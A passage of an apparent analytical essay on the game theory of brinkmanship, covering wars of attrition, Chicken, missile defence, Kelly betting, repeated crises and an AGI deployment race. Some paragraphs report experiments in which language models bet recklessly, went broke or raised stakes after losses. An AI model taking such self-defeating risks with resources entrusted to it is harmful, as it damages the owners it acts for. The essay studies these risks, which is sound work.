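If every step up the scale becomes twice as dangerous, h doubles, and the condition θ × c = h requires c to double too. Both sides then concede twice as fast, so the crisis is shorter, but the chance that disaster comes before a concession is still θ/(2 + θ). Nalebuff found that the expected damage in his game does not depend on how escalation translates into risk, and called this the neutrality of escalation. Sorokin and Winter show that the probability of peace has the same property, including when stakes are private.

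Sorokin and Winter mention hotlines, buffer zones, better early warning and tighter control over launch authority as safety measures. If these only slow the growth of danger, neutrality implies that the two sides will use the extra safety to hold out longer. The measures may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as making a disaster less harmful, but that would change the payoffs, which the neutrality result holds fixed.

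The result also depends on both sides knowing how dangerous each step is. Suppose θ is 1 and both sides believe that a new hotline has halved the danger, when it has changed nothing. They will hold out twice as long, and the chance of disaster will rise from 33% to 50%. If they instead think the danger is twice what it is, the chance will fall to 20%. So in this model, a safety measure that people trust too much could make disaster more likely, and exaggerated fear of escalation could make it less likely. The result also requires that the accumulated risk can rise all the way to certain disaster. If a device kept that risk from ever passing 10%, the chance of disaster would stay at or below 10%.

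This analysis also assumes that escalation only creates risk, but sending more troops into a dispute also raises the chance of winning it. Powell built his 2015 model around this trade-off between power and risk. The challenger chooses how much force to bring, which determines its chance of winning a conventional war. The defender then chooses how likely that war is to become nuclear. More force always carries more nuclear risk, so a challenger that wants to reduce that risk has to accept a lower chance of winning on the battlefield.

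Powell found that when risk rises more steeply in this model, highly violent conflict becomes less likely and lower-level conflict more likely. This formalises the stability-instability paradox, the idea that two states that feel safe from nuclear war may be more willing to fight a large conventional one. The finding concerns how often and how violently states fight, so it doesn't directly contradict neutrality about the total risk of disaster. But it does show that making escalation more dangerous can change the kind of conflict the two sides have, as well as how soon it ends.

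Powell assumes that a defender can adjust the nuclear risk publicly and credibly, but Schram (2025), in the appendix to *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, objects that a defender could pretend to have set up a high-risk system. Powell also lets the defender change the nuclear risk without changing the conventional balance, but troops stationed as a tripwire, as in West Berlin, change both. In Schram's model, nuclear risk comes from the length of the war, and evenly matched sides fight longest. With one set of illustrative values from the appendix, a war between equals has about a 9% chance of turning nuclear, compared with about 3.5% for a war that the defender is 90% likely to win. More force can therefore reduce the risk if it shortens the war. *Threading the Needle* (2025) makes a related argument that challengers can ease the trade-off if they have a limited operation that would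 succeed without crossing the thresholds they want to avoid.

Danger also has a different effect when it is a by-product of competition. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance their capabilities while safety improves at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced firm exceeds what is safe, both face a growing chance of a shared disaster. When the disaster risk, the speed of safety progress and the firms' running profits are all low, racing is the only equilibrium of the type the paper characterises. When all three are high, pacing is the only one. Greater danger can therefore stop this race, whereas it only shortens the war of attrition. A firm in the race wants to be ahead and would prefer to avoid the danger, but a side in a brinkmanship crisis needs the danger to put pressure on its rival.

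### Two risk-averse sides against two risk-neutral ones

Sorokin and Winter assume that all sides are risk-neutral, so they do not compare attitudes to risk. But their result about stakes can be applied to that comparison, because it depends on the stakes ratio in utility, which risk aversion lowers.

Suppose the payoffs of 0, 1 and 1 + θ are amounts of money. A risk-neutral side has a stakes ratio of θ. A side with square-root utility values the same outcomes at 0, 1 and √(1 + θ), so its stakes ratio is √(1 + θ) − 1. Replacing θ with this ratio in the formula gives the chance of disaster for two such sides.

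| θ in money | Tolerated risk, risk-neutral | Chance of disaster, risk-neutral pair | Tolerated risk, square-root | Chance of disaster, square-root pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 29% | 17% |
| 5 | 83% | 71% | 59% | 42% |
| 20 | 95% | 91% | 78% | 64% |

Square-root utility roughly halves the risk when θ is small. It reduces the risk by a smaller proportion when the prize is very large, because even a cautious side will hold out for a long time. If the stakes are private and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is about 6.6% for two bargainers with square-root utility and 12.7% for two risk-neutral bargainers.

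Any other utility function that flattens as money grows also lowers the stakes ratio for every value of θ that a side might have. If both sides share the function, the whole distribution of stakes shifts down, and Sorokin and Winter's stakes result implies that disaster becomes less likely.

Outside wealth weakens the effect, as it did for tolerated risk. If each side with square-root utility had another 100 units that a disaster would not affect, the chance of disaster with θ of 1 would be 33.2%, almost the same as for a risk-neutral pair.

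Two risk-averse bargainers also earn more on average than two risk-neutral ones. When θ is 1, the square-root pair avoids disaster 83% of the time and then has 3 units to share, so each side averages 1.24. Each side of the risk-neutral pair averages only 1, even though it tries only to maximize its average. In the earlier single-offer example, a risk-averse proposer gave up some average income to avoid breakdowns. Here both sides hold out less, so each gains from the other's caution.

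### One risk-neutral side and one risk-averse side

An AI agent may also face a person, and then the two sides have different stakes ratios in utility even if the same money is at stake. For example, one side may be risk-neutral and the other may have square-root utility, with a θ of 1 in money for both. If both sides know this, their stakes ratios in utility are 1 and 0.41, respectively.

There is still an equilibrium in which both sides randomise from the start. Each side must concede at a rate that keeps the other indifferent between conceding and holding out. The cautious side is harder to keep in the contest, so the risk-neutral side must concede about 2.4 times as fast. Disaster happens about 23% of the time, between the figures for two cautious sides and two risk-neutral ones. The cautious side prevails 55% of the time and the risk-neutral side 23%. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from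 the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, calls this kind of equilibrium "quirky" because the stronger player gives up faster than the weaker one.

The possibility of wild types, which singled out the symmetric equilibrium, also rules out this one. Suppose each side has a 1% chance of being a wild type, which never concedes. The ordinary types on both sides must finish conceding at the same level. The risk-neutral side concedes faster once the contest is under way, so the cautious side can finish at the same level only if it usually concedes at the very start. It does so about 93% of the time, and the chance of disaster is about 1.5%.

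On these figures, replacing one of two cautious people with a risk-neutral agent would reduce the chance of disaster from 17% to 1.5%, mainly because the remaining person would nearly always give in. Replacing both would raise it to 33%. I would not expect real pairs to match the 1.5% figure closely, because it is sensitive to the assumptions. If the chance of never conceding were 10% on each side, the cautious side would give in immediately about 74% of the time, and the chance of disaster would be about 6%. If the chance of never conceding were 1% but the stakes ratios were 1 and 0.9, the weaker side would give in immediately only 37% of the time, and the chance of disaster would be about 20%.

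Myatt's general results concern a war of attrition in which players know their own valuation of the prize but not their rival's, and holding out brings a steady loss instead of a risk of disaster. If one player's valuation is likely enough to be very high compared with the other's, then as the perturbation becomes very small, the player who seems weaker almost always quits at the start, even if that player values the prize more. Myatt (2025), in *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition*, adds that small differences in perceived strength have large effects, and that greater uncertainty about a player tends to make that player stronger.

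A risk-neutral side therefore tends to prevail over a risk-averse one when both have the same money at stake and the risk-averse side believes its rival is risk-neutral. Larger stakes for the risk-averse side can reverse this. A side with square-root utility and a stakes ratio θ above 3 in money has a ratio above 1 in utility, so it is stronger than a risk-neutral rival with θ of 1.

The stakes result for equal pairs assumes that both sides' stakes come from the same distribution, so it does not determine the total risk when the distributions differ. In that case, a change on one side alters both sides' strategies and how often one of them quits at the start. Sorokin and Winter give an extreme example in which both sides have an average θ of 1/2, but one side's θ is almost certainly close to 1/2 while the other's could be anything from 0 to 1. The predictable side gives way so early against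 most rivals that the crisis ends peacefully more than 99.99% of the time. If the predictable side learns its true benefit, its θ becomes as variable as its rival's. The two sides are then equal, and the chance of peace drops to 87%.

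## Does a worse disaster make disaster less likely?

A worse disaster lowers the stakes ratio θ if the prize stays the same, so two equal sides should reach disaster less often. But each disaster would do more harm, so the expected damage to each side, which is the probability of disaster multiplied by the harm to that side, may not fall. Whether it falls depends on how the two sides compete.

### One round of Chicken

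Suppose two drivers choose once, at the same moment, whether to hold course or swerve. If only one swerves, that driver loses L and the other gains W. If both swerve, neither gains or loses anything. If both hold course, they crash and each loses C, which is more than L.

Let q be the chance that the other driver holds course. Holding course is then worth (1 − q)W − qC on average, and swerving is worth −qL. In the mixed equilibrium the two are equal, which gives

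q = W/(W + C − L).

The drivers choose independently, so they crash with probability q². The table sets W and L to 1. Its last row uses the payoffs from the example in *Game of Chicken* (2006), an online dictionary entry. The last two columns are for a war of attrition with the same payoffs.

| C | Each driver holds course | Crash, one round | Expected damage, one round | Disaster, war of attrition | Expected damage, war of attrition |
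|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 0.5 | 50% | 1 |
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.1 | 10% | 1 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01 | 1% | 1 |

When the damage from a crash rises from 10 to 100, each driver holds course a tenth as often. A crash requires both drivers to hold course, so crashes become a hundred times rarer and expected damage falls to a tenth of what it was.

In general, expected damage to each driver is

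C × W²/(W + C − L)².

If the value of winning, W, is much larger than the loss from swerving, L, expected damage rises with the severity of a crash, C, until C reaches W − L, and then falls. With W = 11 and L = 1, for example, expected damage is 1.7 when C is 2, 3.0 when C is 10, and 1.0 when C is 100. If W and L are equal, expected damage always falls as C rises.

### Why a war of attrition gives a different answer

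In these payoffs, prevailing is better than conceding by W + L, and disaster is worse than conceding by C − L. The stakes ratio is therefore (W + L)/(C − L), and the formula for two equal sides in a war of attrition, θ/(2 + θ), becomes

(W + L)/(2C + W − L).

When W and L both equal 1, the chance of disaster is 1/C. Making the disaster ten times as bad makes it a tenth as likely, so the expected damage stays at 1.

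When C rises from 10 to 100, each side concedes about eleven times as fast relative to the rate of disaster. The crisis ends as soon as one side concedes, so the extra caution shortens it but does not count twice the way it does in a single round.

The payoffs lead to the same result. Each side does no better on average than if it had conceded at the start, so its average loss is L, or 1. If disaster doesn't happen, each side is equally likely to gain 1 or lose 1, which averages to zero, so the whole average loss must come from disaster. Together the two sides expect to lose 2, the difference between winning and conceding, so in effect they compete until the expected damage equals the prize.

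When W is larger than L, expected damage in the war of attrition rises with C, approaching (W + L)/2. With W = 11 and L = 1, expected damage is 1.7 when C is 2, 4.0 when C is 10, and 5.7 when C is 100. A worse disaster is still less likely, but not by enough to offset the additional harm.

This changes little when the stakes are private. Sorokin and Winter show that the danger accumulated by the time of the first planned concession is, on average, half the smaller of the two sides' stakes ratios. When that danger is small, it is close to the probability of disaster. If a worse disaster cuts every possible stakes ratio θ to a tenth of its value, the probability of disaster also falls to about a tenth, and expected damage hardly changes.

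Something similar happens when one side designs a threat against the other. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) points out that a threat certain to work could be as large as the threatener liked, because nobody would ever carry it out. Threats can fail or go off by accident, so the threatener should use the smallest probability of disaster that works. With W and L equal to 1, the other side tolerates a risk of up to 2/(1 + C), which is 18% when C is 10 and 2% when C is 100. The threatener therefore needs only about a ninth as much probability when C is 100 as when C is 10. If the chance of an accident after the other side has complied is a fixed share of that probability, the expected damage from such accidents is nearly the same in both cases.

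All these calculations treat C as a loss in utility, which matches the loss in money only for a risk-neutral side. Suppose instead that both sides are risk-averse and value a gain or loss of x at −e^(−x/10). In the war of attrition with W and L equal to 1, their chance of disaster is 46% when C is 2, 5.8% when C is 10, and about 0.0005% when C is 100. Their expected money damage falls from 0.93 to 0.58 and then to less than 0.001, while a risk-neutral pair's stays at 1, so risk aversion makes more difference when the disaster is worse.

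C includes only the bargainer's own losses, so harm to other people makes a side more careful only if that side cares about them. The calculations also assume that each side can reduce the danger by giving way sooner. If a false alarm could start a war even without a crisis, making such a war worse would increase the expected damage without making the war less likely.

### When only one side has more to lose

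Oddly, raising one driver's crash cost in the mixed equilibrium makes only the other driver less likely to hold course. In one round of Chicken where W and L are 1 and a crash costs each driver 10, each holds course 10% of the time. If only the first driver's crash cost rises to 100, the first driver still holds course 10% of the time, because that probability depends on the second driver's payoffs, which have not changed. The second driver now holds course only 1% of the time, because any higher chance would make the first driver strictly prefer to swerve.

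The driver with more to lose now prevails 9.9% of the time, and the other driver 0.9% of the time. That first driver's average loss is also lower, at 0.01 compared with the other's 0.1. If this were a prediction, drivers would want to make a crash worse for themselves, for example by removing their own seat belts.

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, made the same argument about crime. In his example, motorists decide whether to speed and police decide whether to enforce the limit. In equilibrium, a higher fine reduces enforcement and leaves the amount of speeding unchanged. Tsebelis argued that theorists who expected less speeding committed the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" by treating a rational opponent as part of nature.

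Weissing and Ostrom (1991) replied that the result holds only in some cases. In *Penalty and Crime*, Tsebelis (1993) defended the result with two further models of police and public, one with incomplete information on both sides and one with more strategies.

Even if Tsebelis is right about speeding, his argument does not carry over to Chicken. He stated the result for games that, unlike Chicken, have no pure equilibrium, meaning no stable outcome in which each side makes a definite choice. The speeding game has only a mixed equilibrium, in which each side chooses with some probability. When the fine goes up, motorists may speed less for a while, but the police then relax and speeding returns.

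Chicken has two other equilibria, in which one driver always swerves and the other always holds course. Suppose the first driver's loss from a crash rises to 100 while the second driver still holds course 10% of the time. The first driver would now lose 9.1 on average by holding course and only 0.1 by swerving, and so swerves. Once the second driver notices, the second driver holds course every time. Neither then has a reason to change, so the driver with more to lose always gives way.

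The mixed equilibrium is easier to defend if the drivers come from one large crowd and nobody can tell them apart. If too many hold course, swerving is the better choice, and vice versa. But this defense doesn't apply when one driver is known to have more to lose. Even in a crowd, an indifferent driver has no positive reason to choose exactly the odds that keep the other indifferent.

In the equilibria where one side always yields, the drivers never crash, whatever the value of C. Making a crash worse therefore cannot make it less likely, though it may help determine who yields.

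This also casts doubt on the mixed equilibrium's explanation of why equal drivers become more careful. In that equilibrium, each holds course less often because a crash would be worse for the *other* driver. Sorokin and Winter's model with private stakes offers a more natural explanation, because each side responds to its own θ. The paradox disappears in that model, but making the disaster worse for both sides still makes it less likely.

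A similar conclusion holds when it is public that disaster would cost one side more, and each side has a small chance of being a wild type that never concedes. Suppose that chance is 1% in a war of attrition, with W and L equal to 1. If disaster would cost one side 100 and the other 10, the side with more to lose concedes at the start about 98% of the time. The chance of disaster is then about 0.04%, compared with 10% if it would cost both sides 10 and 1% if it would cost both 100, so in this example a known difference in costs reduces the risk more than a high cost to both sides.

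### Protection can make an attack more likely

Shelters and missile defences make a disaster less harmful, so they should make it more likely. If two equal sides with W and L of 1 both reduce their loss in a disaster from 100 to 10, the chance of disaster in the war of attrition rises from 1% to 10%. Expected damage stays at 1 because the sides hold out longer, which cancels the benefit of the protection.

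Protecting only one side can be worse than that. Suppose that, in the unequal pair above, the side that would lose 100 gets a defence that intercepts some share of an attack. The other side would still lose 10, and each side again has a 1% chance of being a wild type.

| Share of attacks intercepted | Protected side's expected loss from an attack | Chance of an attack | Chance that an attack gets through |
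|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 50% | 50 | 0.09% | 0.04% |
| 80% | 20 | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 95% | 5 | 1% | 0.05% |

With no defence, the vulnerable side almost always gives way at once. If it has a defence that stops 90% of attacks, the sides are equal, so neither has a reason to give way first, and an attack is over 200 times more likely. Even after interceptions, the defended side is more than 20 times as likely to be hit as it would be with no defence. If the defence improves further, the other side becomes the weaker one and starts to give way.

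Powell found this pattern in a fuller model, which he published soon after President George W. Bush ordered the deployment of a national missile defence in December 2002. The United States first decides whether to intervene against a small nuclear state, and that state then decides whether to resist. A defence with effectiveness e reduces the expected loss from an attack on the United States from d to (1 − e)d, so the United States will tolerate a higher risk. If a government loses nothing by conceding and would accept a 10% risk without defences, it would accept about 18% with a defence that was 50% effective and about 53% with one that was 90% effective.

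In Powell's main example, the United States believes its adversary is very resolute, so without defences it would not press hard. As its defences improve, the United States intervenes more often and holds out longer, and the contest becomes closer. The probability of an attack rises until the defences are very effective, and falls below its original level only if they are almost flawless. The probability that a weapon hits the United States also rises before it falls.

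For comparison, the reported design requirement was 95% effectiveness against a small attack. William Perry, a former defence secretary, expected 80–90% effectiveness in tests within a few years and much less in actual use.

In Powell's model, the United States knows how good its defence is and chooses to run more risk because it can win more often, not because it is overconfident. Its expected payoff rises even though it is more likely to suffer a nuclear strike. Powell described his parameter values as only suggestive, and the level of effectiveness at which the risk peaks depends on how resolute the adversary seems. The peak is much sharper in my table because both sides know each other's costs exactly.

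### A race in which the size of the disaster does not matter

In all the models so far, a side can reduce the danger by conceding. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies a race in which it cannot. Two risk-neutral players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Tan describes as AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks at superhuman speed. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability p the system is safe and the leader wins a prize V. Otherwise a disaster costs each player D. In the winner-takes-all case, the payoffs are

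leader: pV − (1 − p)D − I

follower: −(1 − p)D.

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so leading is better than following whenever pV is greater than I, however large D is. Suppose p is one half, V is 5 and I is 1. If D is 10, the leader expects −3.5 and the follower −5, a difference of 1.5. If D is 100, they expect −48.5 and −50, so leading is still better by 1.5.

Players deploy despite expecting a loss over a range of prizes that Tan calls the "suicide region". In this example, it runs from 2 to 12 when D is 10, and from 2 to 102 when D is 100. A worse disaster widens the region without making anyone wait.

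The deterrent disappears because Tan assumes that a player who waits will face the same disaster with the same probability, since the rival will deploy instead. If neither deployed, both would get zero, which is better than anything they expect from the race here. To see how much depends on this assumption, let a be the chance that the rival deploys if you hold back, and suppose that otherwise nobody does. Deploying is then better only if

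pV − I > (1 − a)(1 − p)D.

D drops out only when a is exactly 1. In the example, when D is 10, a player would deploy if it thought the rival was more than 70% likely to deploy. When D is 100, it would need to be more than 97% sure. A larger disaster therefore does deter deployment if there is a real chance that the rival will hold back too.

Tan defends the assumption by saying that the model describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. He contrasts this model with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose whether to race. In the RAND model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan also contrasts the race with a nuclear standoff, where waiting preserves the status quo and a more destructive war raises the threshold for a first strike.

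The cancellation also requires both players' systems to be equally safe. If a player believes its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's, a larger D gives it more reason to deploy first. By the same algebra, it has more reason to wait if it believes the rival's system is safer.

A penalty that only the leader pays would restore the deterrent. Tan proposes that developers post collateral and forfeit it if they deploy without independent safety certification. In his equations, the leader's expected penalty is 1 − p times the collateral, and collateral of 2D would make a player wait until deployment was worthwhile for both players together. Collateral of D would be enough to eliminate the suicide region as he defines it, since the leader would then deploy only when it expected to gain. Tan accepts that no company or government could post 2D if D were the loss from global ruin,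 but argues that smaller sums would still delay deployment.

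## How small risks add up when crises repeat

The chances of disaster calculated so far are for a single crisis, but rival states, or a firm and its union, usually face each other again. If every crisis carries the same risk p, and one crisis has no effect on the next, the chance of getting through n of them without a disaster is

(1 − p)^n.

If each crisis carries a 10% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in seven crises is 52%. With a 1% risk per crisis, the chance is 63% over a hundred crises.

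| Risk per crisis | Disaster within 10 crises | Disaster within 100 crises | Crises until a disaster is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | 7 |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | 14 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 693 |

Halving a small risk of disaster only roughly doubles the number of crises that two sides can expect to survive. In the war of attrition, two equal risk-neutral sides with a stakes ratio of 0.1 in money reached disaster 4.8% of the time, and two sides with square-root utility did so 2.4% of the time. Over 20 crises, the chance of at least one disaster rises to 62% for the risk-neutral pair and 38% for the risk-averse pair. The risk-averse pair reaches 62% after 40 crises.

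People who live through only a few crises may never notice the danger. A leader who handles five crises, each with a 1% risk of disaster, has a 95% chance of leaving office without one. AI agents could go through crises much faster. If copies of one agent handled a thousand disputes a year, each with a 0.1% risk, the chance of at least one disaster in the first year would be 63%.

### Why the best average can mean near-certain ruin

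Suppose a gambler can bet repeatedly at even odds and wins 60% of the time. A risk-neutral gambler bets everything in every round, because this multiplies the average wealth by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 each time, and any smaller bet gives a lower average. After ten rounds, the average is 6.2 times the starting amount. But the gambler has only a 0.6^10, or 0.6%, chance of winning all ten rounds and ending with 1,024 times the starting amount, and otherwise ends with nothing.

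Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, remarked that such an average "would be little comfort" to a gambler who would probably be broke. Kelly's gambler instead stakes a fixed fraction f of the money in each round. Over a long series of bets, the logarithm of the gambler's money then grows per bet by

0.6 log(1 + f) + 0.4 log(1 − f),

which is highest when f is 0.6 − 0.4, or 20%. This rule for choosing the stake is the Kelly criterion. After 100 bets with the usual 60 wins, the gambler has about 7.5 times the original money.

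A gambler can be ruined even without staking everything. *Optimal Gambling Systems* describes a critical fraction of the gambler's fortune; staking more than this on each bet sends the fortune to zero with probability one, even though every bet is favourable. For the 60% bet, the critical fraction is about 39%. If gamblers stake half their fortune each time, their average fortune grows by 10% per bet, but a typical fortune shrinks by about 3%.

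The economist Paul Samuelson (2011) argued in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, a reprint of a 1971 paper, that having a long horizon does not by itself mean someone should follow Kelly. He accepted that Kelly's gambler is "virtually certain" to end up richer than somebody using another rule, if the series is long enough. But a growth rate is not a utility function, and some people may care more about the rare cases in which the other rule wins. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, Samuelson conceded that the Kelly investor would almost surely beat him, but he still preferred to act on his own taste for risk.

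The square-root bargainer from the earlier examples, for example, maximises expected utility by staking 38% each time, just short of the critical fraction. A typical fortune would then hardly grow, but the bargainer would be right, by its own preferences, to refuse the 20% that the Kelly criterion recommends.

Kelly's paper allows for this, noting that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the answer depends on how the gambler values being broke against having a fortune. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) defends the criterion for practical investing but agrees that Samuelson's objections are theoretically correct. It reports 1,000 simulated runs of 700 bets, with a 14% advantage on each bet. Kelly betting multiplied the starting money more than a hundredfold in 166 runs, but in the worst run it turned 1,000 into 18.

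In *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner (2026) work out which cases determine an investor's choice when the horizon is long. A risk-neutral investor's choice depends on a run of good luck, such as winning every round of double or nothing, that is so rare that the investor will almost surely be disappointed. If the investor is more risk-averse than logarithmic utility implies, the choice depends on a very rare run of bad luck. Only an investor with logarithmic utility, which leads to Kelly's rule, chooses according to the typical course of events. Eden and colleagues take no position on whether it is reasonable to base choices on such unlikely cases.

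*The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* argues that if any utility function is allowed, somebody can use one to justify reckless behaviour. It instead uses the growth rate that a single gambler experiences over time. The objection is a good reason to choose an agent's utility function carefully, but a long horizon does not by itself determine which rule to use. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* evaluates the same 60% bet by dividing average logarithmic growth by its variability, and finds that the best stake is zero.

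People's choices seem to depend partly on whether gambles compound. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports an experiment in which subjects chose roughly as if they had logarithmic utility when gambles multiplied their wealth, and were risk-neutral when gambles added or subtracted fixed sums. If this holds beyond the subjects tested, a person who looks risk-neutral in one-off bargains over small sums may not be risk-neutral when losses compound.

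### When disaster also ends the future

Kelly's rule does not carry over directly to brinkmanship, because a state in a nuclear crisis cannot limit its stake the way a gambler can by betting only a fifth of the money. The state exposes nearly everything it has and can only influence how likely the disaster is. If its utility were logarithmic, it would refuse any risk of losing everything, however small.

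In another of Kelly's cases, which is closer to repeated bargaining, a gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should maximise his average winnings each week, because a lost bet costs him only that week's dollar. Bargainers who meet repeatedly may also have a steady income that doesn't compound, but a disaster, unlike a lost bet, would end their income for all later weeks too.

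Suppose a side normally receives v in each period. In a crisis it can concede and still receive v, or stand firm and receive an extra w, with a probability p that disaster ends all payoffs from the next period on. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of one unit received a period later. The future is then worth

δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv/(1 − δ).

A risk-neutral side gains by standing firm once if w is greater than p times this amount, which means

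p < w(1 − δ)/(δv).

If standing firm would double the side's payoff for the period (w = v), the limit is about 11% when δ is 0.9 and 1% when δ is 0.99. The table also shows the limit if disaster wipes out the current period's payoff too.

| Discount factor δ | Value of the future, in normal periods | Highest acceptable risk, current payoff safe | Highest acceptable risk, current payoff also lost |
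|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No limit | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 11% | 9% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1% | 1% |

Every side in this table is risk-neutral, but a far-sighted side can be very cautious because it has much to lose. A worse disaster lowered the stakes ratio for the same reason. The first row describes an agent whose designers score it on one negotiation at a time. Such an agent ignores later periods even if its owner cares a great deal about them, and would accept a 50% risk where the owner might accept 1%.

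Other dangers can make a patient side less careful. If δ is 0.99, the limit is 1%. If there is also a 5% chance each period that something else will destroy the side's future payoffs, a unit next period is worth 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94, and the limit rises to 6.3%. A side with several dangerous rivals therefore has less reason to be careful with each one.

Telling a model to think about the long run may not be enough either. In *KellyBench*, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) gave language models a bankroll and asked them to maximise its long-term growth by betting on a simulated season of English football. Every model lost money on average over five runs, and several went broke in some runs. The bookmakers' margin of about 5% made it hard to profit, but the models could have avoided ruin, because the rules required only one bet per match day and allowed bets of pennies. The models dated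 from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better.

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), six models went bankrupt in 0–3.1% of games when every bet was $10, and in 5–72% when they could choose any bet from $5 to $100. The wider range would make bankruptcy easier even for a sensible gambler. But the models also raised their bets as a share of their balance by 58% after a single loss. When bets were fixed, that share rose by 10%, because the balance had shrunk. Neither experiment involved a bargaining opponent, but they suggest that a model with a long-term goal can still take risks that defeat that goal.

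### Why patience does not stop the risk from accumulating

A far-sighted side that finds a risk worth running once will find it worth running again, if nothing has changed. Standing firm in every crisis is worth

(v + w)/(1 − δ(1 − p)),

and always conceding is worth v/(1 − δ). The first is larger under exactly the condition on p given above. So if δ is 0.99, w = v and each crisis carries a 0.9% risk, a risk-neutral side stands firm every time. Its chance of disaster within a hundred crises is 60%, and if the crises never stop, disaster is certain in the end.

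The side has not miscalculated, because at the limit standing firm doubles its income and halves the discounted time it can expect to receive it, so the two policies are worth the same. Patience spreads the danger over more crises. A side with δ of 0.9 that runs risks at its limit has a 69% chance of disaster within ten periods, and one with δ of 0.99 has a 64% chance within a hundred. A smaller prize reduces the danger more than patience does. If w is only a tenth of v, the limit at δ of 0.99 falls to 0.1%, and the chance of disaster within a hundred periods is about 10%.

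The race between two firms in Fudenberg and Koh has a similar property. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, and a lower discount rate favours restraint. Yet when the risk is low enough and the firms discount the future heavily enough, racing forever is the only possible outcome in the model. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 5% a year if they raced and 3% if they kept to the speed of safety research, and racing carried a constant 1% risk of disaster each year. By the model's formulas, both firms would earn more on average from racing forever than from both holding back, even though racing would bring a 63% chance of disaster within a century. The two extra percentage points of growth outweigh the 1% annual risk, and because that risk is constant, the discount rate doesn't affect the comparison.

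### If the risk changes from year to year

The formula (1 − p)^n applies when the risk p is the same in every crisis. If the risk varies, the chance of surviving all the crises is the product of the chances of surviving each one, and when the risks are small, it depends mostly on their sum. Disaster is certain in the long run only if that sum grows without limit.

Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989), in *The Probability of Nuclear War*, applied this idea to an annual probability of war that declines over time. If it falls by a constant proportion each year, the probability that war ever occurs stays below 1, whatever the starting point. For example, if the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each year, the annual risks add up to 10 percentage points, and the probability that war ever occurs is 9.5%. If the risk falls by only a hundredth each year, that probability is 63%.

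Avenhaus and colleagues found that war is again certain eventually if the proportional reduction in risk itself shrinks at a constant rate. If the 1% risk falls by 10% in the first year, 9% in the second, 8.1% in the third, and so on, it levels off at about 0.36% a year. The cumulative chance of war would then take nearly two centuries to reach 50%, but it would keep rising.

Governments could reduce the risk by learning from near misses, for example by fixing a faulty warning system or avoiding a type of confrontation that nearly went wrong. Avoiding confrontations may be more reliable because, under the neutrality result for the war of attrition, a repair that only makes each step of a crisis safer would not lower the risk per crisis. Having fewer crises, or less at stake in them, would still help.

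Survival also changes what an observer should believe about the risk. Suppose every crisis carries the same risk of disaster, which is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. The average is 10%. A risk of exactly 10% would give a 48% chance of surviving seven crises, but here the chance is 58%, because the 1% risk accounts for most of the survivals. After seven crises end peacefully, the estimated risk of the next one is 4.5%. Lowering the estimate is sensible, but if the true risk is 19%, it makes both sides more confident when they should be more careful.

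A record without disasters is also weak evidence that the risk is low. The engineer Martin Hellman compares each year of nuclear deterrence to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. Sixty-six tails in a row would have a 52% chance of occurring if the annual risk were 1%, and still a 5% chance if it were 4.4%. Hellman argues that risk analysis can get more from the record by examining how close the world came to nuclear war in those years. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he adds that such calculations can at least rule out extreme estimates. A risk of 1% a day, for instance, would make war almost certain within a year.

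However, dangers cluster, so the risk varies from year to year. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) used American data on false alarms to estimate the danger if the superpowers were ready to launch on warning, before any missile had landed. They concluded that an alarm serious enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of lengthy crises. For a month-long crisis, that is a risk of about 2.3% a day. Two short crises might therefore be safer than a long one. Copies of one AI model create a different kind of clustering, because they may all share the same flaw. For a given average risk, a shared flaw raises the chance of a year with no disasters, but also of a year with many.

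### When one crisis affects the next

In Sorokin and Winter's example, each side knows only its own stakes ratio, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and a single crisis has a 13% chance of ending in disaster. If both sides' stakes are redrawn for each of ten crises, the chance of at least one disaster is 74%. But if the stakes stay the same, the two sides may learn from the first crisis which of them has less to gain. Powell's argument about known tolerances implies that this side should then concede at once in later crises, which would carry no risk.

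This makes the first crisis more valuable to win. Suppose that a side which stands firm once and survives gets the extra w in every later period too, because its opponent now expects it to stand firm and always gives way. The highest risk worth running becomes

w/(δ(v + w)).

When w = v, the limit is 56% for δ of 0.9 and just over 50% for δ of 0.99, compared with 11% and 1% without the reputation. A more patient side still has more to lose from a disaster, but it also has more to gain from years of easy victories, and the two effects nearly cancel. Even a reputation that lasted only ten periods, counting the first, would raise the limit for δ of 0.99 from 1% to about 9%.

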